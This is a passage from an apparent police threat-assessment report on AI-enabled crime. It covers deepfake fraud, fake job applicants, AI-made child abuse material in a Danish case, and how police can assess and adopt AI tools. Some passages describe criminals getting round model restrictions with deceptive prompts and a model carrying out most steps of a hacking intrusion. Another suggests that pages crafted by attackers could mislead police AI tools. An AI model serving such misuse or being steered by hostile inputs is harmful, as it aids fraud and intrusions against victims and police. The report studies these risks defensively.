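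Much of the data comes from companies that sell identity checks. One of them, Smile ID, reported a sevenfold rise in African deepfake incidents between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. Without the underlying counts, a reader cannot tell whether incidents rose from 10 to 70 or from 10,000 to 70,000. These companies see attempted fraud that police never hear about, but they count only attempts against their own customers, and they have a product to sell. A force should ask how many attempts and checks there were and how the company decided that a face was fake.

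Some applicants for remote jobs use false voices or faces in video interviews. The FBI lists signs such as lips that don't match the words, or a cough that can be heard but not seen. Victims reported losses of almost $13 million from AI-related employment scams, but the FBI notes that the fake applicants generally seem to want access to private computer networks. The damage may therefore be recorded later as data theft instead of an employment scam.

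Identity crimes that don't rely on generative AI fall outside this part of the assessment. For example, fraudulent SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number, rose by 327% in Kenya in 2025. INTERPOL explains that attackers often carry out these swaps by deceiving the phone company's customer service staff, which they can do with a confident manner and some stolen details.

### AI used against police

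Criminals impersonate police officers because people tend to obey them. Europol reports that fraudsters now use AI to pose as law enforcement personnel, among other roles. There is no good count of these cases because the FBI's category covers officials of every kind. Only 260 of the 32,424 complaints in that category mention AI. Impersonating police is also an old trick that works without AI. In 2025 the FBI warned about criminals posing as Chinese police and about others posing as its own Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

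A cloned voice could also deceive a force's own staff. For example, a caller who sounds like a detective inspector might ask the control room for a witness's new address. Staff should end the call and ring the inspector back on the number in the force's directory, however convincing the voice is. The force should log each attempt, since nobody else will count them.

False reports take little effort to write with a language model, but police need time to assess them. If an officer needs five minutes to assess an online report, 1,000 false ones take 83 hours. A flood of false reports could hide a genuine emergency or delay the response to one. It could also distort the threat assessment, because the false reports would enter the crime figures for whatever offence they describe. There is little published evidence of such floods against police. A force can watch for them by recording how many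 reports arrive each day, how many share unusual phrases and how many of the people who filed them can't be reached afterwards.

People can use AI to identify officers. In August 2025 Politico reported that activists had used AI to help identify at least 20 masked US immigration officers. The same methods would be a far more serious threat to undercover officers, because one old graduation or wedding photograph may link an officer's false name to the real one. A wrong match could also put an uninvolved person in danger.

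Identifying an officer isn't necessarily a crime, and in a democracy it can be a legitimate way to hold police to account. An assessment should therefore count threats, stalking and the exposure of covert officers, and leave out lawful reporting on officers who work in public. The force can measure its own exposure by running covert officers' pictures through public face search engines, provided the officers consent and the force first checks that the search engines won't keep the pictures.

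### Which models criminals use

Criminals get access to AI in three ways. Some misuse commercial services, sometimes through stolen or resold accounts. Others run open-weight models on their own computers. Others use models that someone has modified by removing the restrictions or by training them further on criminal material.

Europol describes the dark web as an important hub for modified models, which sellers can tailor with malware samples or fraud guides. It also reports that fraudsters frequently use publicly available models, whose restrictions they get around with deceptive prompts. A seller's advertisement is therefore poor evidence that many people use the product. The attackers that the National Cyber Security Centre described in November combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones.

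Whether criminals use a commercial AI service or run a model offline seems to depend on the crime. A fraudster's request for a polite sales script looks much like an ordinary customer's, so a commercial service will often provide it. No reputable service will knowingly produce CSAM, which helps explain why offenders who make it work offline. Hackers have reason to want the strongest model available, which has usually been a commercial one.

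AI companies' reports of misuse are strong evidence that it happened, but weak evidence of how often it happens. A company can detect misuse on its own service, close the account and publish the case, but it cannot see how someone uses an open-weight model on a private computer. If a company reports half as many cases next year, its safeguards may have improved, or offenders may have moved to models that nobody monitors. Companies also decide which cases to publish, and a dramatic case can advertise both their vigilance and the power of their product.

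### Faster old crimes or whole offences?

Police bodies disagree, sometimes within one document, about whether AI mostly speeds up familiar crimes or has begun to carry them out from start to finish. Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) described AI as a catalyst that increases the speed, reach and sophistication of crime, but in its foreword also described new technologies as giving criminals entirely new capabilities. In the fraud chapter of the 2026 IOCTA, Europol writes that the use of AI agents "remains a developing driver for crime", but in the closing chapter it writes that criminals have already begun using agents that can run entire criminal workflows "with little to no human involvement".

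Both statements can be true if a few groups have started and most have not. But the second appears without a supporting case in a chapter about possible future developments, while the chapter on fraud describes chatbots that hand victims over to human operators.

A simple formula helps explain what is at stake. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

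1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *k*]

Suppose operators at a fraud centre spend 80% of their time on people who will never pay, and a chatbot cuts that time to a twentieth. The centre can then handle about four times as many victims with the same staff. A perfect chatbot would only raise this to five times as many, because the operators still have to do the other 20% of the work themselves. If AI took over 99% of the work and did it in a twentieth of the time, the centre could handle about 17 times as many. Partial automation is therefore already a serious matter for police, and automating the last few human tasks could increase the number of victims much further.

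In fraud, several of those tasks are physical. Europol describes associates who travel to countries with loose rules, buy SIM cards in bulk and carry them to where the equipment is kept. Somebody also has to withdraw the money. The evidence on fraud therefore favours the first view, that the methods are old but reach many more victims.

Criminal use of AI has moved further in hacking. In the cases Anthropic published, a model carried out most steps of an intrusion, and the criminal in the first case also used it for extortion. People still chose the targets and made the main decisions. The National Cyber Security Centre judges that recent attacks are not novel, which is consistent with these cases because a model can run a whole attack using only well-known methods. A machine that tries an old method all night can breach a small force's unpatched server.

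AI-made CSAM fits neither view well. One person with a computer can now commit the whole offence of making it, without an accomplice or access to a child, and the model does the central part. This does not require autonomous agents. The answer to the dispute differs by crime type, so an assessment should record one for each.

### Filling in the assessment

National figures can establish that criminals use generative AI, but a force needs to examine its own cases to learn how often. It can draw a random sample of closed files for each major crime type and have trained reviewers sort them into three groups: confirmed AI use (for example, with evidence from a seized device or an account), suspected use, and no sign of use.

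Suppose reviewers find confirmed or suspected AI use in 24 of 200 fraud files, or 12%. With 95% confidence, the share across all the files is between about 8% and 17%. If they find it in 36 of 200 files the following year, or 18%, the increase could still be due to chance, even though the share in the sample rose by half. If they reviewed 600 files each year, the same percentages would show a real increase.

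Reviewers may also find AI in more files because they have become better at spotting it. To check, the force can mix some of the previous year's files into the new batch without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers now find AI in 17% of the old files instead of 12%, most of the apparent rise is due to a change in the reviewers.

The table gives a starting assessment for December 2026. Its judgements are based on the evidence above, and a force should replace them as it gets its own results.

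| Crime type | Does it happen? | Evidence on how common it is | Change since 2025 | What the force can count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | Certainly | Weak | Chatbots screen more victims | Saved adverts, videos and chats that show AI use |
| Cloned-voice fraud | Certainly | Very weak | Unknown | Calls where the victim recognised a voice and the real person denies calling |
| AI-made CSAM | Certainly | Moderate for videos, weak otherwise | Steep rise in videos during 2025 | AI-made share of new material, as examiners judge it |
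| Sexual extortion with altered pictures | Certainly | Weak | More extortion reports, AI's share unknown | Victims who never sent or posed for the picture |
| Hacking | Certainly | Weak | Marked rise since September 2026 | Intrusions where logs or seized tools show AI use |
| Synthetic identities | Certainly | Weak, mostly from sellers of identity checks | Unclear | Accounts whose holder turns out not to exist |
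| Floods of false reports to police | Plausibly | Almost none | Unknown | Sudden bursts of similar reports from people nobody can reach |

Each row also needs a review date. A yearly review may be enough for investment fraud, but the hacking row could be out of date within weeks. The force should therefore check that row against the national cyber agency's alerts every month and change the score when an alert describes systems like the force's own.

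## Investigating AI-enabled crime and building police capacity

In autumn 2023 Danish investigators learned through international police cooperation that someone with an anonymous online profile was using AI to generate abuse images of children and selling them to buyers in several countries. The seller was a man in his twenties from Randers, a town in Jutland. His case reached the Danish Supreme Court, and the search for his customers involved police in 19 countries.

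### From a tip to the Supreme Court

Denmark's National Special Crime Unit (NSK) says in its 2025 annual report that it passed the tip to East Jutland Police, who arrested the man in November 2023. Europol's announcement dated the arrest a year later, but the published judgments, Retten i Randers' *AM2025.06.12V* (2025), support NSK's date. The man had made the pictures with AI programs on his own computer, and police counted 36,209 of them. From March 2023 he distributed pictures through a website, a chat channel and a paid subscription, which earned him at least €3,329.

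He admitted all of this but denied that it was a crime. In January 2025 the district court sentenced him to 15 months in prison and suspended 12 of them. That June the high court raised the sentence to 18 months and suspended none of it. The Supreme Court upheld that sentence on 15 October 2026, almost three years after the arrest, according to B.T.'s *Højesteret straffer kunstigt overgrebsmateriale med børn som rigtige billeder* (2026).

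Danish police also identified 273 subscribers and alerted the authorities in their countries, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Operation Cumberland* (2025). Most of the arrests came on 26 February 2025, in an operation that Europol supported. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports Europol's first totals of 25 arrests, 33 house searches and 173 seized devices. Europol expected more arrests.

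### A law that covers pictures of nobody

The defence argued that a ban on depictions of "persons under 18" didn't cover AI-made figures who only look like children. The courts disagreed, because parliament had extended the law in 2003 to realistic pictures of children who don't exist. The test is whether a picture looks the same as a photograph, or nearly the same. Because the law is based on how a picture looks, it still worked 20 years later for pictures made with completely different technology.

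Because of this legal test, the officer who reviewed the pictures did not count any that were obviously fake, such as people with three or four arms. The Danish parliament, Folketinget, has since widened the law again. The bill covered material that looks realistic as a whole, even if a viewer can tell that a computer made it, and Red Barnet, the Danish branch of Save the Children, reports that parliament adopted the change in May 2025. Some of the pictures that the officer left out might count in a new case.

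Prosecutors also had to prove intent. The man claimed he thought only pictures of existing children were illegal. His chat messages undermined this claim, since in one he predicted he would be in jail within a year. The case would have been weaker if investigators had seized only the pictures.

The same pictures can have a different legal status abroad. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026), by PACT, a US campaign group against child exploitation, covers a federal appeals court's ruling of 25 August 2026. The court held that the US constitution protects possession of such pictures at home if they don't show an actual child. The ruling didn't concern the charges of making and distributing them. Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court to update its guidance, because modern generated pictures are almost impossible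 to tell from photographs.

Europol said that the lack of national laws made the Danish-led operation "exceptionally challenging". A force that plans to send names abroad should therefore ask its prosecutors which acts are crimes in each country, because the law may treat making, selling, buying and possessing differently.

### Looking for real children among generated pictures

Police forces differed in how certain they were that this case involved no real children. New Zealand Police (2025) announced that there were no real child victims. The Danish officer who had looked at every picture told the high court that he judged them all to be AI-generated but couldn't rule out that some came from photographs of real people.

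None of the pictures matched material Danish police had registered in earlier cases. That doesn't show they were synthetic, because a new photograph of a child nobody has found yet wouldn't match either.

Legal sorting separates realistic pictures from obvious fakes, but it can't identify which pictures show real children, because an offender can make a clumsy fake from a real child's holiday photograph. Such a picture might not count towards the charge, yet police may need to find and warn the child. A force should therefore review the pictures twice, first for the charge and then for victims, and the second review should include pictures discarded in the first.

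For the victim review, investigators can:

1. compare every picture with national and international databases of known victims, such as the one INTERPOL runs;
2. search the seized computer for ordinary photographs that the offender may have altered, and for saved records of how he made each picture;
3. group pictures that show the same face or room, because a child who appears consistently across many scenes is more likely to be real;
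4. follow up any picture they can't explain as if the child were real.

None of these steps is conclusive. An offender can generate the same invented face many times, so the third step only helps investigators decide which pictures to examine first.

This work takes time from other cases. Looking at 36,209 pictures for five seconds each takes about 50 hours. The AFP and New Zealand Police worry that realistic fakes divert investigators from children who are being abused.

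Investigators also tried to find out whether the AI models the man used had been trained on real abuse images. One officer tested a model that had not been trained on pornography and found that it couldn't produce any. He couldn't say whether a model trained on adult pornography and drawings of children could have made these pictures. The district court found no basis for concluding that the man's models had been trained on images of real abuse, and suspended 12 months of the sentence mainly for that reason.

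The Supreme Court has since ruled that courts shouldn't consider whether the children are fictitious when sentencing people for possessing or distributing such material. The origin of a model may therefore affect Danish sentences less in future, though it still matters to victims whose pictures may be in its training data.

### Payment records and work across borders

Police could trace the customers because they had paid. Officers in Banja Luka, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, arrested a man who had subscribed through PayPal, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*. The known income of €3,329 averages about €12 for each of the 273 subscribers, so even a very small payment can leave a useful record.

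The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, sets out the powers that such a case needs. The Council of Europe infers from the facts which of them police probably used:

- an order to preserve data, so that a company doesn't delete it while police prepare a formal request;
- an order to produce subscriber, account and transaction records;
- a search of the suspect's home and devices;
- mutual assistance, through which one country obtains evidence for another.

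Preservation is the most urgent of these. A force can ask for it as soon as it has an account name, even if it expects the rest to take months.

A payment shows that somebody bought access, but not what they downloaded. The seller had put his pictures in online storage that customers could open, and Danish police couldn't establish how many pictures each customer had downloaded. Police in each country therefore had to find evidence on the buyers' devices. In Australia, officers searched two men's homes and charged both over material allegedly found there. In New Zealand, police had made no arrests when they announced the operation. The 25 arrests made by then equalled about 9% of the number of subscribers. The subscribers who weren't arrested may include people who used false details, people whose devices held no evidence and people in countries where buying access wasn't a crime.

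This investigation was easier than many will be. An offender who runs a model at home and shares the results for free leaves no payment trail, and one who shares nothing may never come to police attention. A case with 273 named customers is therefore a poor guide to how often a force will be able to trace users of AI-made abuse material.

### What national and European bodies offer

NSK coordinated 19 countries so that East Jutland Police didn't have to. Governments have set up or proposed several other bodies to give local forces similar help.

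| Body | Main job | Money and dates | Results reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSK, Denmark | Investigates serious crime and supports local forces | One centre for common digital crime reports since late 2024 | Convictions, 273 buyers identified, some attacks stopped |
| PoliceAI and its Threat Hub, UK | Tests AI for forces and leads the police response to AI-enabled crime | £75 million over three years, launched June 2026 | Anecdotes from trials before the launch |
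| AI Crime Taskforce, UK | Would track and disrupt criminals' use of AI | Proposed in 2025, with Home Office funding | None, since this is a proposal |
| STARLIGHT, EU | Built AI tools with police | EU research project | More than 70 tools |
| ALIGNER, EU | Planned research and assessed risks | EU research project, final reporting period to September 2024 | A roadmap, assessment methods and a list of AI-supported crimes |

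The UK government's £75 million for PoliceAI comes to £25 million a year, or about £580,000 a year for each of the 43 forces in England and Wales if divided equally. *Police.AI*, a commentary on the plans for the centre from the defence and security think tank RUSI, gave the budget as £125 million. The figures may cover different periods or activities, so anyone comparing PoliceAI with other programmes should state which one they are using.

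At the launch of PoliceAI, the UK government cited a kidnapping case in which software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours and the evidence led to an early guilty plea. In another case, officers used instant translation on a huge collection of text and arrested members of an organised crime gang. Police tested both tools before PoliceAI opened, so the cases show what the tools might do but aren't evidence of the centre's own results. Its main pilots are due to run through 2026–27. The government has already announced that it will extend them to every force in 2027, which leaves little time to revise the plan if the results are poor.

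*AI and Serious Online Crime*, a report by researchers at Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), proposed the taskforce. It would sit inside the National Crime Agency's cyber unit and collect data from across UK law enforcement on how criminal groups use AI. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025) adds that it would be a single point of contact. The agency promised to "closely examine" the recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*.

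The Threat Hub now does part of the job that the researchers proposed for the taskforce, but the two would sit in different organisations. The National Crime Agency runs operations against criminal groups, while the College of Policing, which hosts PoliceAI, mainly trains officers and sets standards. The government plans to move both the agency and PoliceAI into a new national police service, which could bring the two jobs together. Until then, a force that uncovers a criminal AI service needs to know whom to call about the investigation and about the technology.

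The researchers also wanted a working group at Europol on AI-enabled crime, and police intelligence to guide the safety testing of AI models, so that developers can make models refuse more criminal requests. Such testing could help with commercial services, but it would have done little in the Danish case, because the seller ran his programs on his own computer.

STARLIGHT had separate goals for protecting police AI and for combating criminal AI, according to *Law enforcement to fight AI-related crime with AI solutions* from CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects. The results in *Transparent, ethical AI tools making sense of massive and heterogeneous data*, also from CORDIS, relate mostly to investigation. One tool collects and classifies illegal content on the dark web, another looks for suspicious patterns in computer logs, and others search pictures, clean up sound recordings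 or analyse locations. On protection, the article warns that hackers could manipulate police AI and mentions a verifiable chain of custody for evidence. None of the tools it names defends a model against evasion, poisoning or hidden instructions. A force that adopts one of these tools should ask the developers for their attack tests.

ALIGNER produced methods rather than software. CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap for Policing and Law Enforcement* lists a taxonomy of AI-supported crime, a set of cybersecurity requirements and a template for assessing how a police AI system affects people's rights. Several police agencies and research projects have used ALIGNER's results to check whether tools comply with the EU AI Act. Because a free template costs nothing to run and can't be hacked, it may be more useful to a small force than a new tool.

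Two other organisations help forces share what they know. CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, teaches officers from different countries together. INTERPOL can circulate a Purple Notice, which describes a criminal method so that police in other countries can recognise it. A notice might describe how a group runs voice chatbots in fraud calls without naming a suspect. Both the training and the notices depend on forces having someone who can use the information.

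### What a small force needs

A small force can investigate AI-enabled crime without its own AI laboratory. The Danish case required someone who understood image generators, a trained reviewer of abuse images, investigators who could obtain company records, prosecutors who knew the law on synthetic images, and a contact for foreign police. Specialists at the national cybercrime centre did much of the technical work, and the local force made the arrest. The officer who tested the AI model had joined the police only in 2022 and taken further IT courses, so a force can train an officer for this work instead of recruiting an AI researcher.

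This division of work would suit most small forces:

| Task | Local force | National or shared team |
|---|---|---|
| Taking reports | Ask victims what made them suspect AI, and save the original messages and recordings | Compare reports from all forces |
| Seizing devices | Preserve AI programs, model files and chats as well as pictures | Examine the models and generation records |
| Victim identification | Visit and protect children | Compare pictures with databases and train reviewers |
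| Company data | Send preservation requests at once | Keep contacts at companies and handle foreign requests |
| Protecting the force's own AI | Keep the list of systems, control access and report incidents | Test products against attacks and share the results |

Three or four people could do the work in the local column as part of their jobs. One would handle digital evidence, another the force's own AI systems, and another fraud and payment records. Each of them needs a deputy. Anyone who reviews abuse images needs regular breaks from the work and access to psychological support, so no force should rely on a single reviewer.

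Comparing reports nationally helps because local officers see too few cases to notice a pattern. In 2024 NSK noticed an unusual feature shared by several fraud reports from around Denmark, in which the fraudsters had taken over victims' phone numbers by creating electronic SIM cards. The investigation led to a young Danish man in Australia, who confessed to a leading role in a scheme that took 7.9 million kroner from 136 people. If the cases had been spread evenly over Denmark's 12 police districts and the 39 months of the fraud, each district would have seen one every three or four months. NSK doesn't mention AI in this case, but a cloned-voice fraud that moves from town to town would be just as hard to recognise locally.

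Denmark has since centralised more. In October 2025 NSK took over the sorting and initial investigation of most reports of online sexual offences, and since January 2026 it alone has handled ransomware cases. Local officers may lose skills they no longer practise. They will still be the first to arrive at a hacked hospital or a victim's home, so they need to know what evidence to preserve before the specialists come.

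National programmes can also arrive late. RUSI gives the example of the UK's police computer system, which dates from 1974. Its replacement was due in 2020, and by 2021 the estimated cost had risen 68% to £1.1 billion. The police inspectorate has noted that "many national technology programmes have been overdue and over budget". A small force should therefore ask which national services exist today and arrange the rest with a neighbouring force.

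### Should police adopt AI faster?

Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol at the time of the Danish operation, warned that people with little technical knowledge can make abuse images, and that the growing number of these images makes offenders and victims harder to find. She concluded that police would need new methods and tools. In the RUSI commentary, the former INTERPOL director Stephen Kavanagh writes, "Criminal threats have moved on, and we haven't." The CETaS researchers go further than De Bolle and call for rapid adoption of AI to disrupt criminal networks.

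The argument for police use of AI is strong where officers have more material than they can review. Ten officers watching 800 hours of footage at double speed would need 40 hours each, and a kidnapped person may not have that long. If software finds the right clip in three hours, an officer can check it in minutes.

The case for AI is weaker where reviewing evidence isn't the main cause of delay. In the Danish case, 15 months passed between the seller's arrest and the coordinated arrests of his customers. Software that sorted all 36,209 pictures instantly would have saved about 50 hours of viewing, or roughly 0.5% of that time. The rest of the investigation depended on company records, foreign police and the law, and AI could have shortened it only slightly. The software would also have spared an officer from seeing most of the pictures, which is a good reason to use it.

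AI errors also have different consequences for police and criminals. A fraudster whose chatbot annoys 95 people out of 100 has lost nothing and still has five potential victims, but if a police tool is wrong about five people in 100, officers may search innocent people's homes. Criminals can therefore use a new model on the day it comes out, while a police force that tried to match their speed would have to skip the testing that protects the public.

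Europol's critics object to the data collection behind the tools. In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU bodies, ordered Europol to delete data it had kept for too long about people with no established link to crime. Within months the EU amended Europol's rules, which let the agency keep much of the data. Critics saw this as proof of weak oversight, because lawmakers had changed the rules to fit the practice. Europol argued that investigators often can't tell at the start which people in a large seized dataset matter. That is a fair description of investigations, but the same argument would justify keeping almost any data, so it can't by itself settle how long police should keep it. A large store of data about innocent people is also a more attractive target for thieves.

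The UK government wants AI to reduce paperwork, but in a commentary, RUSI objects that AI tools depend on the records officers write. If officers record less, or record it carelessly, the tools will learn from worse data. RUSI compares this to poisoning a model by accident.

Every new tool also gives attackers another target. STARLIGHT's dark web tool, for example, refers uncertain cases to experts. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but criminals write the pages the tool reads, and they could design a page that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence, so that the case is never referred. If a first threat model and attack test take 20 working days per tool, covering 70 tools would take 1,400 days, or more than six years of one person's work.

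The case for faster adoption therefore holds only for some police tasks. A force can move quickly when a tool searches material that police already hold lawfully, an officer can check each result against the original, and a missed result leaves the force no worse off than it was without the tool. Using a tool to translate foreign-language messages, so that police can decide which ones a human translator should read first, would usually meet these conditions. Faster adoption would not be justified for a tool that scores people for risk or needs a new store of data about the public. If neither the force nor a national body has time to test whether a tool can withstand attack, waiting is safer.

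### Measuring whether police work reduces harm

The results reported for these programmes are mostly arrests, tools, trained staff or hours saved. For example, the UK government expects PoliceAI to free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers. This is a forecast of time saved and does not estimate how many frauds or assaults the officers would prevent with that time.

NSK describes one case where police clearly prevented harm. In November 2025, a foreign partner told NSK that criminals were about to lock the computer systems of a Danish educational institution. NSK warned the institution, which secured its systems in time. This success came from sharing information quickly and didn't require a new AI tool, but one case isn't enough to judge how often such warnings work.

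The Danish-led operation would be a good subject for an evaluation. Janofsky reported in *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* that Europol and its partners planned to send warning letters to buyers, visit some of them at home and run an online campaign about the consequences of buying such material. To judge whether this reduced harm, police would need to compare how many of these buyers offended again with how many similar people did who got no letter or visit. They can't ethically delay a visit where a child may be at risk, but they could compare countries that acted at different times. They would also have to check whether buyers moved to another seller.

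Training is easier to evaluate. Suppose 60% of untrained officers correctly preserve the evidence in a simulated voice-cloning fraud, and a course raises this to 80%. A trial with about 80 trained and 80 untrained officers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few small forces could spare 160 officers, but ten forces could each provide 16. They should repeat the exercise six months later, because officers forget skills they rarely use.

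Besides a detection tool's accuracy on test files, a force would want to know whether investigators who use it find real victims sooner and mistakenly drop fewer genuine cases. PoliceAI could measure this in its pilots by randomly choosing which forces get a tool first and comparing them with those still waiting. It would have to choose the measures before the pilots end, because every force will get the tools in 2027, leaving no forces without them for comparison.
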